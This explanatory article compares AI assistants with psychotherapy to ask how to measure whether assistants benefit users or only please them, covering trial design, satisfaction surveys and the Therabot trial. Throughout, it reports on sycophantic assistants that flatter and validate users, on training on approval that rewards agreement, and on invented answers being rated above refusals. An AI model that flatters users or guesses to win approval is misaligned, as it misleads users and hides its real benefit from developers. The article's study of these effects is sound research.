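# Measuring whether AI assistants benefit their users or only please them

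## Approval, benefit and the outcome trial

Many people now bring personal problems, as well as homework and code, to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and researchers often judge these assistants by how much users like them, but finding out whether users end up better off takes a different kind of evidence. Psychotherapy researchers have long needed the same evidence about therapists, and they have designed experiments to get it.

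Suppose a project manager quarrels with a colleague over a missed deadline. She describes the quarrel to an assistant, which agrees that the colleague was careless and that her angry email was fair. She rates the conversation nine out of ten, and the two colleagues avoid each other for a month. Later that year she has a similar quarrel with someone else and describes it to a different assistant, which asks what the other person knew about the deadline and how her email might have read. She finds this tiresome and rates the conversation six. The next morning she apologises for the email, and work resumes by the end of the week.

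The story is invented, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. People who discussed a real conflict with an agreeing assistant rated its answers higher and were less willing to repair the relationship.

Her scores of nine and six measure satisfaction, which here means how much a user says they liked or valued an assistant or a conversation. Benefit means an improvement in the user's life, health, skill or work that would not have happened without the assistant. It is hard to show that the assistant made the difference. Perhaps the second quarrel was milder, or the second colleague more forgiving, and the apology would have come anyway.

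Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when this is not warranted. Researchers can rarely tell whether agreement is warranted in a private quarrel, so they use narrower or broader measures. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count agreement with beliefs known to be false. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, count any active affirmation of the user's views. Cheng and colleagues point out that an assistant can also validate a user by disagreeing with her, for example by telling a user who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

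### Training and judging assistants by approval

Developers shape an assistant's manner late in its training, by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. Evidence that users like a response comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses.

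A second model, the reward model, turns those comparisons into scores. In the usual method, if people prefer response A to response B with probability p, then A's score exceeds B's by ln(p / (1 − p)). If people pick an agreeing response over a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing response scores higher by ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Training then weights each response by e^(β × score), where β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 60% of the time at β = 1, the same rate at which raters preferred agreement, but 88% of the time at β = 5.

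Shapira and colleagues prove that, in an idealised training process, sycophancy rises on a prompt exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones. To check how often real reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and scored them all. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the top-scoring one, generating more answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. So training on approval does not always increase sycophancy, at least on factual questions. The researchers also suspect, but did not test, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up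 button.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that, in scenarios of conflict at work and in private life, users' ratings rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell once the responses became openly sycophantic. Users probably reward only mild flattery, which can pass for good advice.

Companies also use approval to decide which version of an assistant to release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Three days after the rollout finished, it began withdrawing the update because it was too sycophantic. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the signal that had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number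 of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. In its first statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

A/B tests normally assign users to versions at random, as clinical trials do. But OpenAI's test measured only approval. The measures OpenAI names are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

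### Why psychotherapy needed trials

Psychiatrists use the word collusion for a clinician's uncritical acceptance of a patient's unreliable account. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) extends the term to assistants whose training rewards agreement with unchecked input. The comparison is apt because clients tend to like therapists who listen to them and take their side. A colluding therapist may therefore be very well liked, and it is easy to mistake clients' gratitude for recovery.

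Real recovery can also be misleading, because many people get better without help. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* cites remission rates for untreated depression of 23% within three months and 32% within six. Some improvement comes before treatment starts. In *Not just spontaneous remission*, Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) followed 8,744 patients of a Stockholm clinic that offers online therapy. The patients filled in symptom questionnaires when they referred themselves and again when treatment began, typically about seven weeks later. Average depression scores fell from 25.5 to 23.1 on a 54-point scale, and insomnia scores fell by more, relative to their spread. One of the two social anxiety questionnaires showed no such fall.

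Scores may fall partly because people seek help when they feel worse than usual and then drift back towards their own average. Regression to the mean also contributes. Every questionnaire score contains error, so a group selected for high scores will include people who scored high by chance, and their next scores will tend to be lower. In the Stockholm data, most of the fall had little to do with how long patients waited. Huhn and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they mention that patients may overstate their symptoms when asking for help, or feel relief after an assessment.

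Expecting a treatment to help, known as expectancy, can also lift mood, and it is one reason people improve on a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. A meta-analysis of 37 trials, cited by Huhn and colleagues, attributed 35% of the improvement in depression to spontaneous recovery and 24% to placebo effects, which leaves about two fifths for the treatments themselves.

The psychologist Hans Eysenck drew a harsher conclusion, that psychotherapy worked no better than spontaneous remission. *The Other Side of the Coin*, which recounts the dispute, notes that later research has found psychotherapy only slightly more effective than a placebo pill or simple supportive talk. Therapists could not have settled the matter by observing their own patients. *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* lists 26 ways a therapy can seem effective when it isn't, and attributes therapists' trust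 in their own observations to errors such as confirmation bias and the illusion of control.

### The parts of an outcome trial

The project manager can't go through the same quarrel twice, once with each assistant, so an outcome trial compares groups of people. Suppose 200 people with a current conflict at work sign up, and a computer randomly assigns 100 to the agreeing assistant and 100 to the questioning one, forming the two arms of the trial. Because assignment is random, people with mild quarrels or patient colleagues will be about equally common in both arms, as will people with traits that nobody thought to measure. If people chose for themselves, those who most wanted to hear that they were right might all pick the agreeing assistant, and the arms would then differ in their people as well as their assistants.

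Participants answer the same questions before their first conversation, as a baseline, and again at fixed times afterwards. Both arms will probably improve, for the same reasons as in Stockholm. Natural recovery should be about the same in each arm, so subtracting one arm's result from the other's removes it. These two arms can show which assistant is better, but researchers need a third arm without an assistant to find out whether either one brings any benefit.

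Ibrahim and colleagues ran a trial of this fuller kind, randomly assigning 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. After a baseline survey, those with an assistant discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. They answered questions after each session, each week and at the end.

A trial with so many measurements is likely to show some difference by luck. If researchers test twenty independent outcomes on two identical assistants, and accept a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Researchers therefore name a primary outcome in advance as the trial's main test. They also preregister the trial, filing a dated plan of its outcomes and analyses before they see the results, so that readers can tell which findings were predicted and which may be luck. For instance,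 Ibrahim and colleagues reported that people in the sycophantic arm were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people in the neutral arm. Their plan had labelled this measure exploratory, so the result is weaker evidence than one from a main test.

Judging the size of a difference requires knowing the spread of the scores. The effect size d divides the difference between two arms' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average. A similar measure, g, adds a small correction for small samples. Suppose that after a month the agreeing arm averages 18 on a 40-point scale of stress at work, the questioning arm averages 15, and the standard deviation is 6. Then d = (18 − 15) / 6 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the questioning arm is less stressed than about 69% of the agreeing arm.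 The difference in social satisfaction was smaller, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20).

Any such figure would be different if other people had taken part. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true value, calculated by a method that would capture it in 95% of repeated trials. With 100 people in each arm, the interval around a d of 0.5 runs from about 0.22 to 0.78. With 20 in each arm, it runs from about −0.13 to 1.13, so the questioning assistant might have had no effect or even done some harm.

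In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned people to four versions of one assistant. In discussions of policy, people rated a version built to put accuracy before agreement 0.64 points less satisfying than the unmodified version on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.90. A separate group used the same versions to improve emails. The estimated effect of the accuracy-first version on the emails' final quality was 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18. This interval includes zero, so the study did not detect a difference in quality. There may still be a small one, but a large one is unlikely on tasks this simple.

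### Specific ingredients and non-specific factors

A trial may show that an assistant helps without showing which part of it helped. Psychotherapy researchers separate specific ingredients from non-specific factors. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* defines specific ingredients as techniques that belong to a particular therapy, such as gradual exposure to feared situations in cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety. Non-specific factors come with any therapy, such as a warm and genuine relationship, hope, and a convincing account of what is wrong and why the treatment should work. For the questioning assistant, the prompt to consider the colleague's side would be a specific ingredient, while its patience and the user's belief that an intelligent machine can help would be non-specific factors.

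Researchers still disagree about whether specific techniques or non-specific factors contribute more. Supporters of non-specific factors point out that quite different therapies tend to work about equally well, but those therapies could produce similar results in different ways. In *Not Just Nonspecific Factors*, Zilcha-Mano, Roose and colleagues (2019) object to the label "non-specific" because they think expectancy and the alliance (the bond between client and helper, and their agreement on goals and tasks) can be active ingredients of treatment.

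If an assistant's attention and warmth leave a user less depressed than she would otherwise have been, that is a benefit rather than mere flattery, even if no special technique contributed. A developer who credits the improvement to such a technique needs more evidence, such as a comparison with a sham assistant that is just as warm but lacks the technique.

A randomized trial can still mislead. *How to prove that your therapy is effective* (Cuijpers and Cristea, 2015) is a mock guide for developers of useless therapies. It advises them, among other things, to raise participants' hopes, recruit few people, compare the therapy with a waiting list and leave disappointing trials unpublished. To detect such methods, a reader has to ask what the researchers compared the treatment with, how they measured the result, through what relationship the treatment worked, and which people they counted.

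What a trial shows depends on its comparator, meaning whatever people get in place of the tested assistant. In the preprint of their conflict study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told one assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The gap between those arms could come from flattery, criticism or both, so a neutral arm is useful. The result also depends on which outcomes are measured. Asking users how helpful the conversation felt only measures their satisfaction again. Alliance scales measure the relationship, but a user may feel a strong bond with an assistant that merely agrees.

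The choice of whom to count matters because some people drop out. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in the questioning arm quit in irritation, and the researchers average the results of only the 70 who stayed. The assistant may then look better than it was, because the average leaves out the people it served worst.

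## How far satisfaction and benefit come apart

Outcome trials are slow and expensive. A company could skip them if its most satisfied users were reliably the ones who had benefited most. Psychotherapy researchers have looked for such a link for decades, usually by comparing clients' reported satisfaction at the end of treatment with the change in their symptoms.

### Satisfied clients and measured change

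Many clinics use the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, or CSQ-8. *Relationship between satisfaction with mental health services* lists its eight questions, including how good the service was and whether the client would recommend it to a friend or come back. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 8 to 32.

Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items*, tested a four-question version of the client satisfaction questionnaire on 467 psychiatric outpatients in Trondheim, Norway. The patients also filled in a short questionnaire on anxiety and depression before and after treatment. Satisfaction and improvement in symptoms had a correlation of 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Satisfaction correlated a little more strongly, at 0.53, with how well patients could work, run a home and keep up relationships after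 treatment. In *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8*, which used all eight questions with similar patients, the correlation with symptom change was about 0.36.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other. Improvement in symptoms therefore accounts for about 21% of the variation in satisfaction in the first study and 13% in the second. The rest comes from measurement error and other influences on satisfaction, perhaps a kind therapist or a short wait.

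Both figures are imperfect estimates of the correlation between satisfaction and benefit. One of the four questions in the shorter version is whether the services helped the client deal with her problems, so simply thinking she has improved raises her satisfaction score. Improvement also includes recovery that would have happened without therapy. A client who recovers this way may well credit the therapist and report more satisfaction, which strengthens the correlation even though the therapy did nothing for her. On the other hand, a four-question symptom scale is imprecise, and random error pulls correlations towards zero. The true correlation between satisfaction and benefit could therefore be weaker or stronger than these figures.

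Some researchers have found no link between satisfaction and improvement. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* contrasts older studies, in which clients with better outcomes were more satisfied, with later ones, in which clients who had got worse were as likely to be satisfied as those who had improved. In *Examining the Impact of Patient-Reported Hope for Improvement and Patient Satisfaction*, about 79% of patients with depression were satisfied with their clinician early in treatment, but their satisfaction did not predict whose depression would lift. About half were satisfied with the treatment itself, so many were satisfied with their clinician but not with their treatment.

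Satisfaction can also be high before a treatment has had time to work. *Helping Opioid Use Disorder and PTSD with Exposure (HOPE)* reports a pilot study of a therapy for people with both opioid addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. Clients' average score on the CSQ-8, a satisfaction questionnaire, was 27.8 out of 32 at the first session and 31.2 at the twelfth. A score that starts so close to the maximum cannot rise much, even if clients benefit a great deal later.

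### The Consumer Reports survey

The best-known attempt to judge therapy by asking patients came from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests and rates products. In 1994 it added questions about mental health care to its annual survey on cars and appliances. In *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, Seligman (1995), a psychologist who advised the magazine, called the result the most extensive study of the subject on record. Of the 180,000 readers who were sent the questionnaire, about 22,000 replied. Of those, 7,000 answered the mental health questions, including 2,900 who had seen a mental health professional.

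According to Macmillan's *Evaluating Psychotherapies*, a textbook chapter, almost 90% of the 2,900 respondents were at least fairly well satisfied. Among those who had felt very poor at the start, 54% said treatment had made things a lot better, and another third said somewhat better.

The magazine's analysts measured the effectiveness of therapy on a scale from 0 to 300 by combining three equally weighted scores: how much the treatment had helped with the original problem, how satisfied the reader was with the therapist, and how much the reader's general emotional state had changed. Because satisfaction made up a third of the measure, two readers who had improved equally could score as much as 100 points apart.

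Howard, Krause and colleagues (2001), in *Syzygy, science, and psychotherapy*, list three common objections: people who felt that therapy had helped them were more likely to respond, their memories were probably too favourable, and the outcome questions were of doubtful validity. On the first objection, Brock, Green and colleagues (1996), in *The Consumer Reports Study of Psychotherapy*, called it a fatal flaw that most of the mental health data came from only 4% of the people contacted. The 4% figure overstates the problem, because many of the other readers presumably had not sought help and had nothing to report. Seligman partly answered the objection by pointing to a second survey, in which the magazine paid for people's postage and time. The response rate rose from 13% to 38% and the results were the same, although most people still did not respond.

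The lack of a comparison group was a more serious problem. Improvement was high for every kind of treatment and every disorder, and Seligman acknowledged that this might mean people had simply got better with time. About 3,000 readers who had talked only to friends, relatives or clergy could have served as a rough comparison group, but the magazine did not ask them for detailed results.

Seligman compared groups within the data instead. Readers who had been in treatment for less than a month averaged 201 points, and those with more than two years averaged 241. He treated the first group as close to untreated and took the difference as a sign that therapy works. But if he was right about the first group, people with almost no treatment already reached two thirds of the maximum score, and only the 40-point difference could be credited to therapy. That difference may also have another source,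 since people who enjoy therapy probably stay in it longer and rate it higher.

Nielsen and colleagues tested this with 302 former clients of a counselling centre, who had completed a standard symptom questionnaire during treatment and answered the magazine's questions at least six weeks after it ended. At this centre, clients who had stayed in therapy longer were more satisfied, but they did not report more emotional change or a better resolution of their problems, and their measured symptoms had not improved more.

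Seligman defended the survey by arguing that trials leave out much of what therapists do in practice. In a trial, therapists usually give a fixed number of sessions from a manual to people with a single diagnosis. Outside trials, they continue until the client is better or gives up, they change methods when one fails, and most of their clients have several problems at once. This is a good reason to study ordinary therapy, but a survey of it still needs something to compare the results with. Jacobson and Christensen (1996), in *Studying the Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, replied that clinical trials could answer all of Seligman's questions. They likened the survey to Eysenck's 1952 attack on psychotherapy, which the field had rejected even though it avoided some of the survey's faults. Seligman himself wanted future surveys to question people before and after treatment.

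### Why "did it help?" gets a rosy answer

To answer this question, a client has to remember how she felt months ago, compare that with how she feels now, and decide whether the therapy made the difference. She can go wrong at each step. Suppose her score on a depression questionnaire falls from 16 to 12. If she now remembers the beginning as bad enough to have scored 20, she will report twice as much change as the questionnaires recorded. She may also assume that three months of therapy must have done something, or feel disloyal calling a kind therapist's work useless. And she cannot observe how she would have felt without therapy.

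*Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings* (Meyer, Richter and Raspe, 2013) calls the client's answer "reported change". Researchers can instead calculate "measured change" from questionnaires completed at different times. Common questionnaires on anxiety and depression cover only the past two weeks, so the client never has to remember further back. This removes most of the memory problem, but a comparator is still needed.

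*Single-Item Patient-Rated Helpfulness and Improvement as an Alternative to Standardized Questionnaires* (Sewerynek, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compared clients' own ratings with changes in their questionnaire scores. The clients were 135 young adults in England who had received cognitive behavioural therapy by text chat. About six weeks after their last session, they answered yes or no to whether the sessions had been helpful. About 27% answered yes although their scores had not reliably improved, meaning by more than measurement error could explain. Only 9% answered no although their scores had reliably improved. Some of the 27% may have been right, since they could have kept improving after the last session or got help with something the questionnaires did not cover.

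The form of the question mattered too. The yes-or-no answers correlated at only 0.30 with the change in anxiety scores and 0.20 with the change in depression scores. The correlations were higher, at 0.45 and 0.42, for a second question that asked how much the clients' symptoms and daily functioning had improved and offered five answers from "much better" to "much worse".

Routine care shows a similar gap. In *The Effectiveness of Online Cognitive Behavioral Treatment in Routine Clinical Practice*, 83% of the 1,107 patients who filled in an evaluation called online therapy effective. Among patients who completed treatment, 72% showed reliable improvement, compared with 55% of all 1,500 who enrolled if those with missing scores are counted as unchanged. The second rate is lower because patients who stay to give their opinion tend to be the ones who did well.

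Nielsen and colleagues found that clients' answers to the magazine's question about emotional change correlated strongly with measured change but sharply overestimated it. For example, if every client overstated her improvement by five points, the answers would still correlate perfectly with measured change, but their average would be five points too high.

An error of that kind would cancel out in a trial, as natural recovery does, if it were equally large in both arms. But an assistant that keeps telling users how much they have improved may enlarge the error. The more flattering assistant would then seem to help more, even if users' symptoms had changed by the same amount in both arms.

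Ratings given after an experience are sometimes more accurate than those given before it. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies I* describes people who rate their knowledge of a topic higher before a class than after it, because the class has shown them how much there is to know. Subtracting the first rating from the second would suggest that the class had reduced their knowledge. Someone who studies statistics with an assistant could easily rate herself the same way, and a test of her skill would be better evidence than either rating.

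### Ratings of assistants

The correlations from therapy describe differences between clients of the same service, but a developer usually needs to know whether the version of an assistant with the higher average rating also helps people more. Suppose a new version flatters everyone, which adds one point to every rating and does nobody any good. Within each version, the users who gained most may still give the highest ratings, so the correlation stays the same. But a developer who chose by average rating would pick the flattering version. Finding out whether the higher-rated version helps people more takes an experiment that varies the assistant.

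Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) ran three experiments on quarrels with about 2,400 people. Even a single interaction with a sycophantic assistant made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the assistant more. Willingness is only an intention, and some of these people may really have been in the right, in which case they did not need to apologize. The experiments show that approval and willingness to make up can move in opposite directions, but only trials that follow people for weeks can show what happens to the relationships.

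Naveed and Fain compared approval with accuracy across four personas, which they created by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. They told the objective persona, which put accuracy before agreement, to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. They told the soft-sycophantic persona to look for reasons why the user might be right and to disagree only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline persona had no special instructions.

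The researchers first had each persona answer factual questions while a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. The objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%. On a separate test without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave in rather than its underlying accuracy. The hard-sycophantic persona's score mainly confirms that its instructions worked, since the researchers had told it to yield.

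The 200 people who discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, found the objective persona less satisfying and less respectful than each of the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. They rated neither sycophantic persona significantly above the baseline on any of these measures.

One likely reason is that the baseline was already quite sycophantic, so further flattery may have had little room to increase approval. On three sets of test questions, the baseline agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The researchers also gave each persona 1,591 conflicts, told once from each side. The baseline cleared both parties of blame in 25% of them, and the hard-sycophantic persona did so in 63%.

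In the email study, 198 other people each wrote two drafts and revised them with a persona's feedback. An AI model graded the emails, and the drafts improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average. Final quality did not differ detectably between any of the four personas, even though people who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 to 9 for the others.

Different people wrote the emails and rated satisfaction, so the results cannot show that anyone preferred an assistant that served them worse. The instructions also changed the personas' tone, not just their readiness to agree, so users may have rated the objective persona lower because it sounded cold.

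Users also dislike an assistant that admits it cannot answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with answers that were either correct or invented. Most participants also saw some refusals. On a five-point satisfaction scale, participants rated correct answers about 0.75 points above invented ones, and invented ones about 1.5 points above refusals. On average they also rated the invented answers 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they had not simply mistaken one for the other.

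When only two of the 18 answers were refusals, a short explanation, such as that the assistant had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, an explanation made no significant difference. At the end, people who had met refusals rated the whole system about as favourably as those who had not. A developer who trains on ratings of single answers could therefore teach an assistant to guess, even though users would not think worse of an assistant that sometimes declined. The participants had not chosen the questions and did not have to act on the answers, whereas someone who had relied on an invented answer might later rate it very differently.

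People can also misjudge benefit when no one is flattering them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

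That slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In February 2026 METR published results from a later experiment, in which AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for programmers who had taken part before and 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks when they might have to work without AI. The first trial is still evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work.

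### When satisfaction is informative

A pleasant conversation has some value to the person having it, even if nothing changes afterwards. Satisfaction also affects whether people keep using something that helps them. Suppose a demanding assistant lowers stress by 5 points in people who keep using it, but half of its users quit. A friendlier one lowers stress by 4 points in those who stay, and 20% quit. If those who quit gain nothing, the average benefit across all users is 2.5 points for the demanding assistant and 3.2 for the friendlier one. Pedersen and colleagues cite research linking high CSQ-8 scores with both adherence to treatment and better outcomes. But satisfaction can also keep people using an assistant that does nothing for them.

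Ratings are most informative when users can check the result. Someone who asks how to stop a tap dripping will know by the evening whether the advice worked, so a rating given then is decent evidence of benefit. An earlier rating, given before trying the advice, mostly reflects how convincing it sounded. A user who asks about a quarrel may never find out who was right, and the assistant's reply may itself change her view of it.

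Reports of getting worse deserve particular attention. In the study by Sewerynek and colleagues, none of the clients who said their symptoms had worsened met the criteria for recovery or reliable improvement, although there were few such clients. The ratings of the objective persona suggest that complaints about a tiresome or disagreeable assistant are much weaker evidence of harm.

The project manager gave her scores of nine and six right after the conversations. If the company had instead asked her a month after each quarrel whether she and her colleague were working together again, the second assistant would have scored higher. The company still would not have known whether the assistant was the reason they were.

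## What the assistant is compared with

Some studies have no comparison group, so they, like the company that questions its users a month later, cannot show whether the assistant made the difference. Malgaroli (2025), for example, followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health, measuring their symptoms every two weeks for up to six weeks and again at ten weeks.

### Why people improve without an assistant

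Symptoms at the Stockholm clinic eased before treatment began. Two possible reasons are natural recovery and regression to the mean, which can lower a group's average score even if nobody's health changes.

Suppose 1,000 people answer an advertisement for a new assistant and fill in a depression questionnaire. Their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The researchers admit the roughly 500 people who score 10 or more, and their average is about 14. Some of them are usually that depressed, while others had a bad week or misread a question. If scores taken a month apart correlate at 0.7, the best prediction of a person's second score is 10 + 0.7 × (first score − 10). The predicted average for the admitted group is therefore 10 + 0.7 × 4, or 12.8.

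The average has fallen by 1.2 points although the assistant had no effect. Because the researchers admitted only the higher-scoring half, the standard deviation in the group is only about 3, so the fall amounts to a within-group d of 0.4. If they had retested all 1,000 people, the average would still have been 10, because rises among those who first scored low by chance would have offset the falls among the others.

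Assessment can change people too. Someone who answers questions about her mood every two weeks may notice that she feels worse when she stays at home, and start going out more. Many app developers include such self-monitoring on purpose. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) covers 169 trials. Depression fell by about 0.24 standard deviations more in groups that monitored themselves than in groups that did not, though the groups differed in other ways, so self-monitoring may not be the cause. Of the 167 comparison groups, 21 also monitored themselves, and their members may have benefited.

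A new technology can also raise people's hopes for a while. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a chatbot used alongside group therapy, lists this novelty effect as a possible reason the students improved, along with the therapy itself and the experience of taking part in research.

In *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023) pooled 107 trials of digital treatments for depression and looked only at the 11,803 people in the comparison groups. Their depressive symptoms had fallen by 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks, 0.55 after 9 to 24 weeks and 0.81 after 25 to 48 weeks. Different trials contributed to each figure, so the figures do not trace the recovery of a single group, and some of these people received information or ordinary medical care. Still, a developer who reported that users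 improved by 0.4 standard deviations after two months would be reporting roughly the same improvement as occurs in people who never use the product.

In Palmer (2025), anxiety fell by a within-group d of 1.1 among everyone who started a digital anxiety programme. Compared with people waiting for treatment, the effect was 0.8.

### No treatment, waiting lists and usual care

The simplest comparator is no treatment, where participants only answer the same questionnaires as everyone else. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, included such an "assessment-only" group alongside groups that used a therapy chatbot or ChatGPT. Comparing the groups removes the effects of natural recovery and of answering the questionnaires. It does not remove the effect of disappointment on people who hoped for help and were refused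 it, who may lose heart or find help elsewhere.

Researchers often put the comparison group on a waiting list, promising them the treatment once the trial is over. Of the 167 comparison groups that Kraiss and colleagues studied, 60 were waiting lists, 23 received usual care and 20 received no intervention. Waiting lists are attractive because everyone eventually gets help, but a person who expects help in four weeks may put off seeing a doctor or trying to change anything herself. The assistant would then look better than it is, because the comparison group would be doing worse than if it had been left alone.

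Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested this idea on 185 problem drinkers who had answered newspaper advertisements in Toronto. Everyone received the same kind of personalised report on their drinking. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the report was the treatment, and told the rest that it was only information and that the treatment would follow in four weeks.

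After four weeks, the two groups did not differ overall on any of the three planned measures of drinking. But being told to wait seemed to slow change, without stopping it, in people who had already begun trying to drink less. Those who believed they had received the treatment went from 32.6 drinks a week to 14.5, while those who believed they were waiting went from 35.5 to 21.4. Among people less ready to change, both groups ended at 24 or 25 drinks a week. The study was small and exploratory, and people may simply have read the report more carefully when they thought it was a treatment.

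Tong and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which people on waiting lists did worse than people offered no treatment. They think their results refute the idea that waiting lists do harm, because people on waiting lists in the trials they pooled improved by 0.29 standard deviations. But those people might have improved more if they had not been promised treatment.

Usual care is whatever people would ordinarily get, such as visits to a family doctor, antidepressants, therapy or nothing. Researchers can use this comparison to test whether an assistant adds anything to the help people already have. But usual care varies widely. In a well-funded clinic it may be hard for an assistant to beat, while people recruited online may get no care at all, so researchers need to record what participants received.

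The choice between these comparators has a large effect on the result. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Each trial tested a psychological treatment for adult depression that involved some human support against a waiting list, usual care or both. The paper calculated how much each arm improved and how much the arms differed at the end of treatment.

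| Effect size (g) | Waiting-list trials | Usual-care trials |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in people who got therapy | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Improvement in the comparison group | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Difference between arms after treatment | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The third row is not exactly the first minus the second, because the researchers calculated it from a different standard deviation and a larger set of trials. The rows still clearly show that therapy patients improved about equally in both kinds of trial, and that most of the gap comes from the comparison groups.

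These trials were not assigned to their comparators at random, so they also differed in other ways. For instance, the waiting-list trials were slightly older and more often recruited people from the community. The gap in results remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. The gap between the two kinds of comparison group was less certain because it was no longer significant after a correction for unpublished trials. It also looks smaller in a simple count, in which symptoms at least halved for 16% of people on waiting lists and 19% of those in usual care.

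Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that waiting lists artificially hold people back, and that researchers should stop using them in trials of this kind. Another possibility is that usual care helps. In that case, a waiting-list trial would fairly estimate how much better therapy is than nothing, but would exaggerate what therapy adds to usual care. Both explanations may be partly true. Under either, a developer can expect to report a larger benefit by comparing an assistant with a waiting list than with usual care.

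### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers trained on model dialogues between therapists and patients. It generates its own replies instead of choosing from a script. In 2025 the researchers published a randomized trial of it, which Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* calls the first of any generative AI therapy chatbot.

The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day to talk, and for another four they could keep using it without prompts. Users sent Therabot 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health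 treatment*, a summary from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth centre to which the trial's leaders belong. Participants filled in standard symptom questionnaires after four and eight weeks.

Dartmouth's announcement led with the improvement among Therabot's users. Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. The university repeated these figures in July 2026, in *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*. All three figures measure change only within the group that used Therabot, so they include any improvement that would have happened without it.

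The trial's paper in NEJM AI, by Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, also includes results for the waiting list. After four weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot's users and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. People without access to Therabot therefore improved more than half as much as the users behind the 51% figure. If the two groups started with similar scores, the extra fall among Therabot's users was about 24% of their starting score.

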